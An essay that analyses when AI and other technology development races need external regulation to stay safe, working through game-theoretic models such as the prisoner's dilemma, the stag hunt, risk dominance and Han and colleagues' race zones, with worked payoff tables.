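# When does a technology race need an external rule to be safe?

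## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A technology race is a contest to develop something new in which most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Companies race for patents, states race for weapons, and AI companies race to build more capable systems. A team can gain time by skipping tests, reviews and safeguards, but any resulting accident may hurt that team, its rivals, or people outside the race. Economists, philosophers and evolutionary theorists have modelled this problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit will slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. They wrote in the same month that the heads of several American AI companies came out in favour of slowing down and critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

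Ordinary competition is more forgiving than a race, because a bakery that opens a month after its rival can still sell bread. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reserve the word "race" for competition in which the first company to finish gets the largest reward and each later one gets less. They admit that AI may not fit this definition. Late entrants can sometimes learn from the leader's research for free and overtake it, and there may be no finishing line, only a permanent struggle to stay ahead. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to rush, and most of the worry about safety goes away.

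Suppose that being first is worth a lot. A company can develop safely, by taking precautions that require money and time, or unsafely, by skipping them to go faster. Without a rival, it will take whatever precautions its customers, the courts and the regulators make worthwhile. Once a rival appears, each month spent on testing becomes a greater disadvantage. If one company trims its testing, its expected place in the race improves and the others' get worse, which gives them a reason to trim as well. In the end the ranking is roughly what it would have been anyway, but every product is more dangerous, even though no company wanted an accident. Askell and colleagues describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes that its own interest lies in defecting. By cooperation they mean only keeping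 up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete over everything else.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability law, industry self-regulation and market pressure already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They expect those pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little reason to consider damage from a catastrophe beyond that amount. If they are right, some races look safe partly because external rules already apply to them.

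### What racers do, and what would be best

Arguments about races often confuse what the racers will do, what would be best for the racers jointly, and what would be best for everyone, including outsiders. These three can differ, and an outcome that is better for the racers can be worse for everyone overall, or the reverse.

In a price war, companies undercut one another until none of them makes much money. All of them would prefer to stop, but their customers would not want them to, and antitrust law exists partly to keep the companies from agreeing to stop. Companies that pollute to stay competitive are trapped in the same way, but their competition harms the public. So the fact that competitors are trapped is not, by itself, a reason to help them stop.

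Racers may also be content with an outcome that is bad for others. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a team facing a safe rival earns 2.4 if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. Facing an unsafe rival, it earns 2 if unsafe and 0.6 if safe. Being unsafe earns more either way, and two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so within a round there is no conflict between private and joint interest (game theorists call this pattern Deadlock). Conflict comes from the setback probability, p, which is the chance that a team that always develops unsafely loses everything it has gained. Over the whole race, two teams that always play safe expect 59 each, and two that never do expect 68 × (1 − p) each. These are equal when p is about 13 per cent. The teams would jointly prefer safety above that level and the risk below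 it.

If p is 10 per cent, two unsafe teams expect 61.2 each, 2.2 more than they would get from safe development. The experiment does not include bystanders, but if each team's setback also did them damage worth 40, the expected damage would be 4 per team, more than the 2.2 each team gains. Unsafe development would then be best for the racers but worse for everyone taken together. An agreement among the racers would not help, because they would lose by agreeing to be safe.

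An external rule can help only where racers would otherwise act differently from what is best for them jointly or from what is best for everyone. It matters a lot which of these two standards a model uses. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the conditions of a race into three zones and conclude that regulation improves welfare in only some of them, but they measure "social welfare" as the average payoff of the players, which leaves out effects on bystanders.

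### Three small games

A public good is something people can use even if they haven't paid for it, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Openly published research on how to test a dangerous product is an example. In a hypothetical case, four teams can each spend 10 on such research, and each contribution gives every team, including the contributor, a benefit of 4. The table shows one team's net result.

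| | No other team pays | One other pays | Two others pay | Three others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This team pays | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| This team does not pay | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Keeping the money is better by 6 in every column. Yet if all four teams keep it, they end with 0 each, and if all four pay, they end with 6 each. Caution creates the same problem when an accident would harm everybody, because the team that slows down bears the whole disadvantage of doing so but shares the reduction in danger with its rivals. The incentives are different if the good appears only once contributions reach a target, as in the collective-risk dilemma, where a group probably loses what it has left unless enough members contribute.

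The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player game with the same temptation. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) uses the numbers below, relabeled here with "safe" for cooperating and "unsafe" for defecting. Each entry is the payoff to the team choosing the row.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
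|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 4 | 2 |

A team does better by going unsafe whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is safe, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival is unsafe. So both teams go unsafe and get 2 each, though they would each get 3 if both were safe. This is the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome at which neither team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

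The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's remark about hunters who need each other to bring down a deer, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect otherwise. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone brings nothing.

| | Rival is safe (stag) | Rival is unsafe (hare) |
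|---|---|---|
| Safe (stag) | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe (hare) | 3 | 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both teams act safely and one in which both act unsafely. Both teams prefer the safe one, but doubt about whether the other will act safely can keep them from reaching it.

Writers disagree about which of these games an AI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on such dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence. In this model, the type of game depends on how bad each state thinks it would be to lose control of the technology. If both think it would be mild enough, racing is the only stable outcome. If they think it would be worse, there is a range in which a mutual pause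 is also stable, and the remaining obstacle is each state's fear of being the only one to pause.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma above there is a 60 per cent chance of another, and that players have only two strategies. They can always defect, or they can cooperate until the other side defects and then defect from then on, which Skyrms calls Trigger. Two Trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When a defector meets a Trigger player, the defector expects 7 and the Trigger player 4. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. Repetition helps less in a race with a finishing line. If one sudden advance could decide the race, as Askell and colleagues point out, it is closer to a game played once, and the threat of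 later retaliation loses its force.

### What a rule has to change

Let q be the probability a team assigns to its rival being safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, safety then brings 3q + 1(1 − q) on average, and unsafe development brings 4q + 2(1 − q). Unsafe development brings exactly 1 more at every value of q, so a team gains by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will be safe. In the stag hunt, safety brings 4q on average and unsafe development brings 3, so a team will choose safety without an external rule if it puts q above three quarters.

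Askell and colleagues derive five levers from this comparison: the level of trust and the four payoffs in the table. Cooperation becomes more attractive when trust is higher, when teams gain more from mutual safety, when a team loses less by being the only safe one, when a team gains less by being the only unsafe one, and when mutual unsafety is worse. A fine on unsafe development lowers the payoffs for being the only unsafe team and for mutual unsafety. A credible inspection report works mainly through trust, but it achieves nothing on its own in a prisoner's dilemma.

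Legal scholars are especially fond of the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008), which found it mentioned in more than 3,000 publications in a law review database. McAdams suggests this is partly because a legal sanction can make every player in the game better off, which makes the case for law unusually strong. Stag hunts belong to the larger family of coordination games, in which payoffs alone do not settle the outcome, and history, culture and expectations help to decide it. In these games, a law may work simply by being public. According to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, where people have some common interest in coordinating, stating a required behaviour tends to make them expect others to follow it, and that expectation is self-fulfilling even without sanctions.

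Stag hunts are not always the easier problem, because an adjustment can solve a prisoner's dilemma without solving a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues say that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the two tables above give a counterexample. A fine of 1.1 on unsafe development solves the prisoner's dilemma because it lowers the unsafe row to 2.9 and 0.9, which makes safety the better choice in both columns. In the stag hunt, the same fine lowers the value of the hare to 1.9, which is still more than the 0 a team gets for hunting the stag alone. Two teams that each expect the other to develop unsafely would therefore do the same and pay the fine.

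An external rule is a requirement that is backed by an authority outside the race and changes what racers gain or lose. Fines, licences, bans and legal liability all qualify. Market pressure does not, because no authority backs it. A promise among racers qualifies only if someone outside the race can enforce it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise does not change the payoffs of 4 and 3. In a stag hunt, a promise may be all the teams need, but the outcome is still self-organised, meaning that racers reach it through their own choices and imitation, with no outside authority.

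Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, dispute the common assumption among political theorists that promises fail without an external enforcer wherever there is a strong temptation to break them. They point out that people who share fisheries, forests, grazing land and irrigation systems in many cases hold one another to commitments without relying on outside authorities. Their experiments included an "internal sword", their term for participants' power to punish each other. Such punishment changes payoffs just as a fine does, but it is still self-organisation because it comes from within the group. Some arrangements combine internal and external enforcement. For example, American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

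### Risk dominance and imitation

Risk dominance is one way to predict which of two stable outcomes a game will reach. The risk-dominant outcome is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. The term does not refer to physical danger, and the risk-dominant outcome of a race can easily be the dangerous one. In a symmetric two-player game, we can find it by comparing the row totals in the payoff table. For the stag hunt above, safety totals 4 + 0 = 4 and unsafe development totals 3 + 3 = 6, so unsafe development is risk-dominant even though both teams would rather be safe together.

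Constant defection is also risk-dominant in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only narrowly. It scores 7 + 5 = 12, while Trigger scores 7.5 + 4 = 11.5. With these payoffs, Trigger becomes risk-dominant once the chance of another round exceeds two thirds. In the stag hunt, the fine of 1.1 lowers the total for the unsafe choice to 1.9 + 1.9 = 3.8, just under the 4 for safety. Safety therefore becomes risk-dominant, even though mutual corner-cutting remains stable.

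Evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that players calculate, gives a reason to use this sum. Players in a population meet repeatedly, each with a fixed strategy. From time to time, one player compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. Han and colleagues set the probability of copying at 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's payoff minus one's own and β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0, the probability is 50 per cent whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, the value used for their main results, a player who trails by 10 copies with a probability of about 73 per cent. Players also occasionally make errors or try something new, but the analysis assumes this is so rare that the population normally settles on one strategy before another appears. It then compares each strategy's chance of spreading from a single player to a whole population that plays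 the other. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy has the better chance. As a strategy spreads, the share of its players' opponents who also use it rises from almost none to almost all and averages half, which is why both columns of the table get equal weight.

Skyrms reports that when errors are rare, a population playing a stag hunt with payoffs like his spends almost all its time hunting hare. It reaches that state sooner if the players are arranged in a circle and meet only their neighbours. But if players can choose their partners, and adjust those choices faster than they revise their strategies, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the rest slowly follow their example. This solution seldom applies to a technology race, because a company can seldom choose its rivals.

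## A two-team race model and its three zones

Han and colleagues apply this kind of imitation to a race between two teams. The first team to complete W rounds of development wins a prize B, such as control of a new market. If they finish together, they split it. In each round, the teams also share a smaller benefit b from selling intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. A safe team pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

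Unsafe teams run two risks. A team that has been unsafe throughout has probability p of losing everything it has gained, and a team that has been unsafe half the time has probability p/2. In any round, someone may also catch a team cutting corners, and its product then earns nothing for that round. Han and colleagues describe this second risk as a simple form of regulation.

Each player in the population follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player starts with safe development and then copies the rival's previous move. The first two strategies are enough to work out most of the results.

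### What each team earns

Han and colleagues measure success by average payoff per round, so a team that wins the same prize in fewer rounds has a higher payoff. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and each get half the prize B, or B/(2W) per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize in W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. Two unsafe teams split the prize after W/s rounds, for sB/(2W) each per round. An unsafe team's payoff is then multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of a setback.

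In what Han and colleagues call the early regime, the race is short and the prize is much larger than anything a team can earn on the way. Their main example has W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. A safe team that won alone would get 100 per round from the prize, while the whole market for intermediate products is worth 4. Leaving out b and c therefore changes the payoffs very little, and they reduce to the following, in units of B/W.

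| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

The zero in the top row means that a safe team with an unsafe rival gets no part of the prize, even if it finishes only a moment later. Most of what follows depends on this assumption.

### Two lines, three zones

Safe development is jointly better when two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones:

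1/2 > (1 − p)s/2

Multiplying both sides by 2 gives 1 > (1 − p)s, so 1 − p < 1/s. Safety is therefore jointly better when p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe development is risk-dominant when the top row of the table has the larger total:

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2

The right-hand side is 3(1 − p)s/2. Multiplying by 2 again gives 1 > 3s(1 − p), and so p > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe team can expect the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against an unsafe one. A safe team can expect only half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

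If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the two lines fall at p = 0.33 and p = 0.78. Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where the teams jointly prefer unsafe development and imitation leads them to it. Above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where they jointly prefer safety and imitation leads them to it. Between the two lines is the dilemma zone, where the teams jointly prefer safety but imitation leads them to unsafe development.

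Han and colleagues checked this with a simulated population of 100 players, at s = 1.5 and with a 50 per cent chance of detection in each round. The always-unsafe strategy dominated at p = 0.6, in the dilemma zone, while the always-safe and conditionally safe strategies dominated at p = 0.9, in the compliance zone. Including the round benefits again, an all-safe population earns 51 per player per round at either value of p. An all-unsafe population earns 30.6 at p = 0.6, which is 40 per cent less than an all-safe one.

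A later version of the model, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, adds a fourth strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. This version still predicts a switch from unsafe to safe choices as risk rises. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports its predicted share of unsafe choices as 99.2 per cent at low risk, 98.0 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. People who played the race in the laboratory switched much less sharply.

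### What Han and colleagues conclude about rules

They conclude that regulating unsafe behaviour is necessary in the dilemma zone, has no effect in the compliance zone and may do harm in the innovation zone by reducing the teams' welfare. At p = 0.1 and s = 1.5, two unsafe teams earn 68.9 each per round and two safe teams earn 51, so forcing both to be safe would reduce their payoff by about a quarter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises follow-up work in which sanctions on all unsafe conduct reduced such conduct in the dilemma zone but also held back beneficial innovation in the innovation zone. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for a general audience, warned against a single rule for all AI races and thought the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate.

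The case against rules in the innovation zone depends heavily on averaging payoffs per round. If teams cared only about how much they won, not when, two safe teams would expect B/2 each and two unsafe teams (1 − p)B/2 each. Safety would then be better for the teams together at any p above zero, and the innovation zone would vanish. Averaging per round makes sense if a winner can go straight on to another race, or if people badly need the product soon. It makes less sense if the prize is a market position that lasts for decades, because getting it a few months early adds little. In the game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, speed helps a team win but does not end the race sooner. The innovation zone in that game is small and exists only because unsafe teams earn more in each round.

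In the model, a rule with a weak penalty can fail even if it catches every unsafe team. A team that is caught loses its sales for the round but can still win the prize. At p = 0.6, an unsafe team caught in every round would still get 60 per round against a safe rival, more than the 51 it would get by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it would get 30 by being unsafe and 3 by being safe. Han and colleagues also tried making a caught team lose its sales for many later rounds, but the results for a short race were exactly the same.

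### Two different games inside the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues compare whole populations and row totals. They do not draw a line for the simpler question of whether a team would want to be safe if it knew that its rival was safe, but their payoffs contain the answer. Against a safe rival, a safe team gets 1/2 and an unsafe team gets (1 − p)s. Safety is the better reply when

1/2 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/(2s).

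At s = 1.5, this calculation puts the line at 0.67, inside the dilemma zone. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67. From 0.67 to 0.78, it is a stag hunt in which unsafe development is risk-dominant.

The table below gives the full payoffs per round with the settings of the simulation, including the benefits b and the cost c.

| p | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Type of game |
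|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 1.8 | 121.0 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60.5 | 30.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 51 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 23.0 | Stag hunt, unsafe risk-dominant |
| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 | Stag hunt, safe risk-dominant |

The two parts of the dilemma zone need different rules. At p = 0.7, a trustworthy inspection of both teams might be enough, but at p = 0.6 the rule has to change the payoffs. If teams were certain to be fined for each round of unsafe work, a fine of 10 would turn the p = 0.6 game into a stag hunt, 20 would make safety risk-dominant, and 29 would make safety the better choice whatever the rival did.

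Beliefs about the race itself also matter more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the published version of their paper, Han and colleagues cite the Thomas theorem, the idea that a belief can become real through its consequences, and suggest that believing in a race for supremacy may be enough to produce one. Their payoffs support this between 0.67 and 0.78. A team that wrongly thinks its rival is cutting corners will cut them too, which gives the rival a good reason to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma below 0.67, correcting the mistake would not help.

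The next table shows how all three lines depend on the speed advantage.

| Speed advantage (s) | Safe is jointly better above | Safe is the best reply to safe above | Safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A larger speed advantage makes unsafe development more common, but it also narrows the dilemma zone, because the teams gain more from going faster together. The dilemma zone is widest when the speed advantage is tiny. At s = 1.1, precautions barely slow the teams, and they jointly prefer to take them at almost any level of risk. They still skip precautions until p reaches 0.70, because a lead of any size wins the whole prize. Speeding up safety work would therefore not solve the problem unless it removed the speed difference or made it too small to decide who wins.

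### Why high risk does not guarantee safety

Two unsafe teams can still be stuck when p is above 0.78, even though the model implies that no rule is needed there. In the first payoff table, a team facing an unsafe rival gets (1 − p)s/2 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The unsafe payoff is higher for any p below 1, so neither team gains by switching alone. The round benefits change this only slightly. With the simulation's settings, all-unsafe remains an equilibrium until p reaches about 0.98.

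At p = 0.9, two unsafe teams each expect a payoff of 7.7, while they would each expect 51 if both were safe. If only one switches to safe, its expected payoff falls to 1.8. The claim that they will reach safety without a rule therefore rests on risk dominance, which here predicts how a large population behaves in the long run. It doesn't predict whether two particular companies will stop cutting corners when each sees the other doing it.

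The safe outcome is much easier to reach when it is risk-dominant, as at p = 0.9, than it is at p = 0.7. At p = 0.9, safe players earn more than unsafe ones once they make up about 14 per cent of the population, compared with about 79 per cent at p = 0.7. But even 14 per cent can be hard to reach. Calculated with the simulation's copying rule and settings, the chance that a single always-safe newcomer takes over an all-unsafe population of 100 is about one in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred if copying were random. Once the population is safe, a single unsafe newcomer has practically no chance of taking over, which is why the long-run average is almost entirely safe. Stronger imitation would make it even rarer for an all-unsafe population to become safe, because the first few safe players earn less than the unsafe ones and would switch to unsafe play sooner.

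Thousands of failed attempts to switch to safety don't affect a long-run average, but a technology race may end before one attempt succeeds. Han and colleagues allow that encouraging safety could be useful in the compliance zone while participants are still exploring and don't yet imitate the most successful behaviour enough. Teams that have already settled into cutting corners seem to need that encouragement at least as much. A temporary rule might be enough, because once both teams had switched, they would stay safe without it.

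### Why conditional safety does not help in a short race

Han and colleagues find that adding conditionally safe players does not move either line of the short race, although the similar Trigger strategy can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a conditionally safe team meets an unsafe one and s is 1.5. In the first round, the conditionally safe team advances by 1 step and its rival by 1.5. From the second round on, both advance by 1.5, so the conditionally safe team stays half a step behind until the end and gets none of the prize. If it meets another conditionally safe team, both stay safe and split the prize. In units of B/W, it therefore earns 1/2 against its own type and 0 against an unsafe team. An always-safe team earns the same, so the same inequalities apply.

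The threat of retaliation also does little to deter the unsafe team. With no chance of detection, the rival's switch to unsafe development cuts the team's earnings from intermediate products from 2.4 to about 2.0 per round. The team still collects the prize at a rate of 150 per round, as long as it avoids a setback. Askell and colleagues' worry about races decided by one sudden advance applies here, even though the race lasts many rounds, because the first round decides the outcome.

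Conditional safety can matter a lot when the prize is smaller relative to the round benefits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the prize is 100 and the race lasts nine rounds on average, so the rounds are also worth competing for. If teams could only be always safe or always unsafe, safe would be the best reply to safe above p = 0.515, and all-unsafe would remain an equilibrium up to p = 0.921. But at p = 0.9, a conditionally safe team facing an unsafe one expects 16.6 over the race, while an unsafe team facing another unsafe one expects only 6.8. The conditionally safe team stays half a step behind, which gives up the prize but protects its earnings from the rounds, because only winners and teams that tie can suffer a setback. All-unsafe is therefore not an equilibrium at this level of risk once conditional safety is available, and conditional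 safety is the only equilibrium.

### If the loser gets something

In this model, two unsafe teams can be stuck at almost any level of risk because the slower team gets nothing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models of AI development mostly assume winner-takes-all races, although shared safety benchmarks, joint testing and agreements to spread extraordinary profits could favour cooperation over racing. If the slower team kept a fifth of the prize, then at s = 1.5 safety would be risk-dominant from p = 0.64 instead of 0.78. Above p = 0.73, a team would do better by being safe even against an unsafe rival, so both teams being unsafe would no longer be an equilibrium.

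Han and colleagues also assume that a safe team gets nothing when its unsafe rival suffers a setback. In some industries, the safe company would carry on and win. If one drug fails in trials, for example, a competitor can still sell its own. Suppose a surviving team takes the whole prize whenever its rival collapses. At p = 0.7, a safe team facing an unsafe one would then expect about 72 per round, compared with about 39 if it also cut corners. Safety is also the better reply to a safe rival at that level of risk, so the teams would not need a rule or trust in each other to choose it. The original assumption fits better if an accident destroys the market as well as the team that caused it.

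The lines also assume that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks, where players compete with and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks in which a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much less common across almost all conditions, and the dilemma zone posed less of a problem. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that rules aimed at a small minority of participants on such networks could influence the whole population.

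## How the zones move with more racers, longer races and wider harm

The lines at 0.33 and 0.78 apply to a short race between two teams, where a team's accident hurts only that team. Han and colleagues relax each of these conditions, partly in the supporting information to their paper, and some of their conclusions change a lot.

### More racers

Suppose N teams race for the same prize. If all are safe, they finish together and each gets 1/N, again in units of B/W and leaving out the small benefits from each round. If any team is unsafe, the safe teams get nothing and the unsafe ones split the prize. Each of m unsafe teams therefore expects (1 − p)s/m.

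With several rivals, risk dominance compares the two choices across every possible number of unsafe rivals, from none to N − 1, and gives each number equal weight. The total for unsafe development is (1 − p)s × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The sum in the second brackets is written H_N. The total for safety is only 1/N, because a safe team gets a share of the prize in just one case, when all its rivals are safe too. Safety is risk-dominant when

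1/N > (1 − p)s·H_N, or p > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

With two teams, H_N is 1.5 and N·H_N is 3, which gives the same line as before. The line for joint interest does not move as teams are added, because safety is jointly better when 1/N > (1 − p)s/N, and N cancels out.

The table shows the results for s = 1.5. Han and colleagues do not give the middle column, but it follows from the same payoffs. If all its rivals are safe, a team can expect (1 − p)s from being unsafe and 1/N from being safe, so safety is its best reply when p is above 1 − 1/(Ns).

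| Number of teams | Safe is jointly better above | Safe is the best reply to safe rivals above | Safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

One reason is that sharing the prize becomes less attractive. A safe team among five gets a fifth of the prize instead of half, while the only team to cut corners still gets all of it. The other reason, which Han and colleagues stress, is that a single unsafe team can take the prize from everyone else. If each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, a safe team with one rival will share the prize nine times out of ten. With four rivals, all of them will be safe only 66 per cent of the time. A team with these beliefs would choose safety when p is above 0.68 with one rival and above 0.89 with four.

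So the number of teams can change the forecast even if the technology and its dangers stay the same. At p = 0.9 in the model, two teams end up safe but five end up unsafe. Each of the five can then expect about 3 per round from the prize, although each would get 20 if they were all safe. The compliance zone shrinks towards nothing as the number of teams grows, and with five teams it already covers only the top 6 per cent of the scale. Han and colleagues write that the zone disappears, which is not strictly true.

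Extra racers also weaken one way out of the two-team dilemma. If a safe team could carry on and win after its unsafe rival collapsed, two teams would choose safety at p = 0.7 without a rule. With five teams, a safe team facing four unsafe ones wins only if all four collapse, which has a 24 per cent chance if their setbacks are independent. So it expects about 24 per round from the prize, roughly what it would get by cutting corners too. If its four rivals were safe, it would expect 45 by cutting corners and 20 by staying safe.

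### Longer races

In this model, a race is long when the income from each round matters more than the prize, however many years it lasts. Han and colleagues keep the prize at 10,000 but stretch the race to a million rounds, so the prize adds only 0.01 per round, compared with a market for intermediate products worth 4. If the prize were a billion, a race of a million rounds would still be short, because winning would be worth 1,000 per round.

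Two safe teams now earn b/2 − c each per round, which is 1 with the usual settings of b = 4 and c = 1. Two unsafe teams save the cost of safety, but they may suffer a setback, and someone may catch them cutting corners. Let f be the chance of detection in any round. If one of the two teams is caught, the other takes the whole market, so the pair loses its sales only when both are caught, with probability f². Each therefore expects (1 − p)(1 − f²)b/2, and safety is jointly better when

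p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − f²)).

Speed no longer matters, because two equally fast teams split each round's market in half whether both are slow or both are fast, and there is no prize worth hurrying for. Detection matters instead, as the table shows for s = 1.5.

| Chance of detection (f) | Safe is jointly better above | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
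|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Imitation can make teams too careful here, whereas in the short race it made them too reckless for their own good. With f = 0.5 and p = 0.2, each team's payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 0.96 | 1.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which safety takes the place of defection. A team earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe teams would each earn 1.2 and two safe teams only 1. The reason is the 1.8 at the top right, which includes the customers a safe team gains if its rival is caught. That gain gives each team a reason to be safe, but it only moves money from one racer to another. Han and colleagues conclude that authorities should encourage risk-taking in this part of the long race, and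 that one way to do so is to monitor less. If nobody checked, the teams in this example would settle on unsafe development and earn 1.6 each.

Some of the assumptions behind that conclusion are hard to accept. The model treats the sale of an unsafe product as pure gain unless someone finds out. Less monitoring raises "welfare" partly because customers keep buying products they would reject if they knew how the teams had made them.

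Safety is also very expensive in the example, taking half of what a safe team would otherwise earn in each round. Without detection, the joint-interest line is 2c/b, so if safety took only a tenth of those earnings, the line would fall from 0.50 to 0.10, leaving little room for beneficial risk-taking.

The low-detection part of the result depends on how the payoff formula treats a conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe rival. The team copies its rival from the second round on, so in a long race it is unsafe almost all the time. Han and colleagues describe the risk of a setback as growing with a team's own share of unsafe rounds, which would expose this team to nearly the full p. Their formula leaves out this risk for the team, which makes conditional safety look better than it should. If the team bore the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would become risk-dominant exactly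 at the joint-interest line. With no detection, teams would then not be too careful at any level of risk. They would be too careful only where the chance of detection is above about 18 per cent, because of the monitoring itself.

Adding racers to the long race widens the odd range in which the model implies that teams should take more risks, because each team pays for its own precautions out of a market that does not grow. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, two teams jointly prefer safety above p = 0.33, but five teams do so only above p = 0.83, because precautions now use up five sixths of the market. The threshold for conditional safety stays at 0.17, so the range becomes four times as wide. If five teams shared only the original market of 4, they would never jointly prefer safety, because they would all lose money by it.

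A regulator who mistakes one kind of race for the other could therefore do the opposite of what the model recommends. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues give self-driving cars that outdo the average driver as an example of a goal that is not far off, and AI that can do anything humans do as one that would probably take very long to reach. But a race toward a distant goal can still be short in the model's sense if the prize is large enough, and few prizes would be larger than that kind of AI.

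### Harm to rivals

So far, a disaster has harmed only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues add shared risk with a parameter γ, the share of its payoff that a safe team loses when its unsafe rival has a disaster. At γ = 0 the risk is private, and at γ = 1 the safe team loses its whole payoff. The safe team's expected payoff against an unsafe rival is multiplied by 1 − pγ.

They find that γ makes almost no difference in a short race, with two teams or with more. This is because the safe team has little to lose, so the result doesn't show that racers in general behave the same way whether or not their accidents hurt rivals. With the settings used earlier, a safe team facing an unsafe one earns 1.8 per round, because the rival takes the prize. Losing part of that hardly matters next to payoffs of 50 or 150. With the round benefits included, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the risk-dominance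 line from 0.768 to 0.774.

The line would move much further if teams already had something valuable to lose. Suppose each team has a business worth as much per round as the whole prize, and a disaster destroys it. At s = 1.5, safety is then risk-dominant above p = 0.41 if a team's disaster hurts only itself, and above p = 0.54 if it ruins the rival as well. Shared harm makes teams less careful because a rival's mistakes can ruin even a safe team, so each team gains less from being safe.

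Unsafe development also spreads as γ rises in the long race, where safe teams do have an income to lose. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because the teams there were too careful to begin with. At γ = 1, the line for conditional safety meets the joint-interest line. Their claim that shared risk reduces the need for intervention is correct within the model, but it depends on the same generous treatment of conditionally safe teams.

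The parameter also leaves out harm between two unsafe teams. Each keeps its payoff with probability 1 − p, as if one event decided the outcome for both. If each team could cause its own disaster, and either one would ruin both teams, they would keep their payoffs only with probability (1 − p)². At s = 1.5, they would then jointly prefer safety above p = 0.18, but safety would be risk-dominant only above p = 0.71. Both thresholds would be lower, and the dilemma zone between them would be wider.

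### Harm to outsiders

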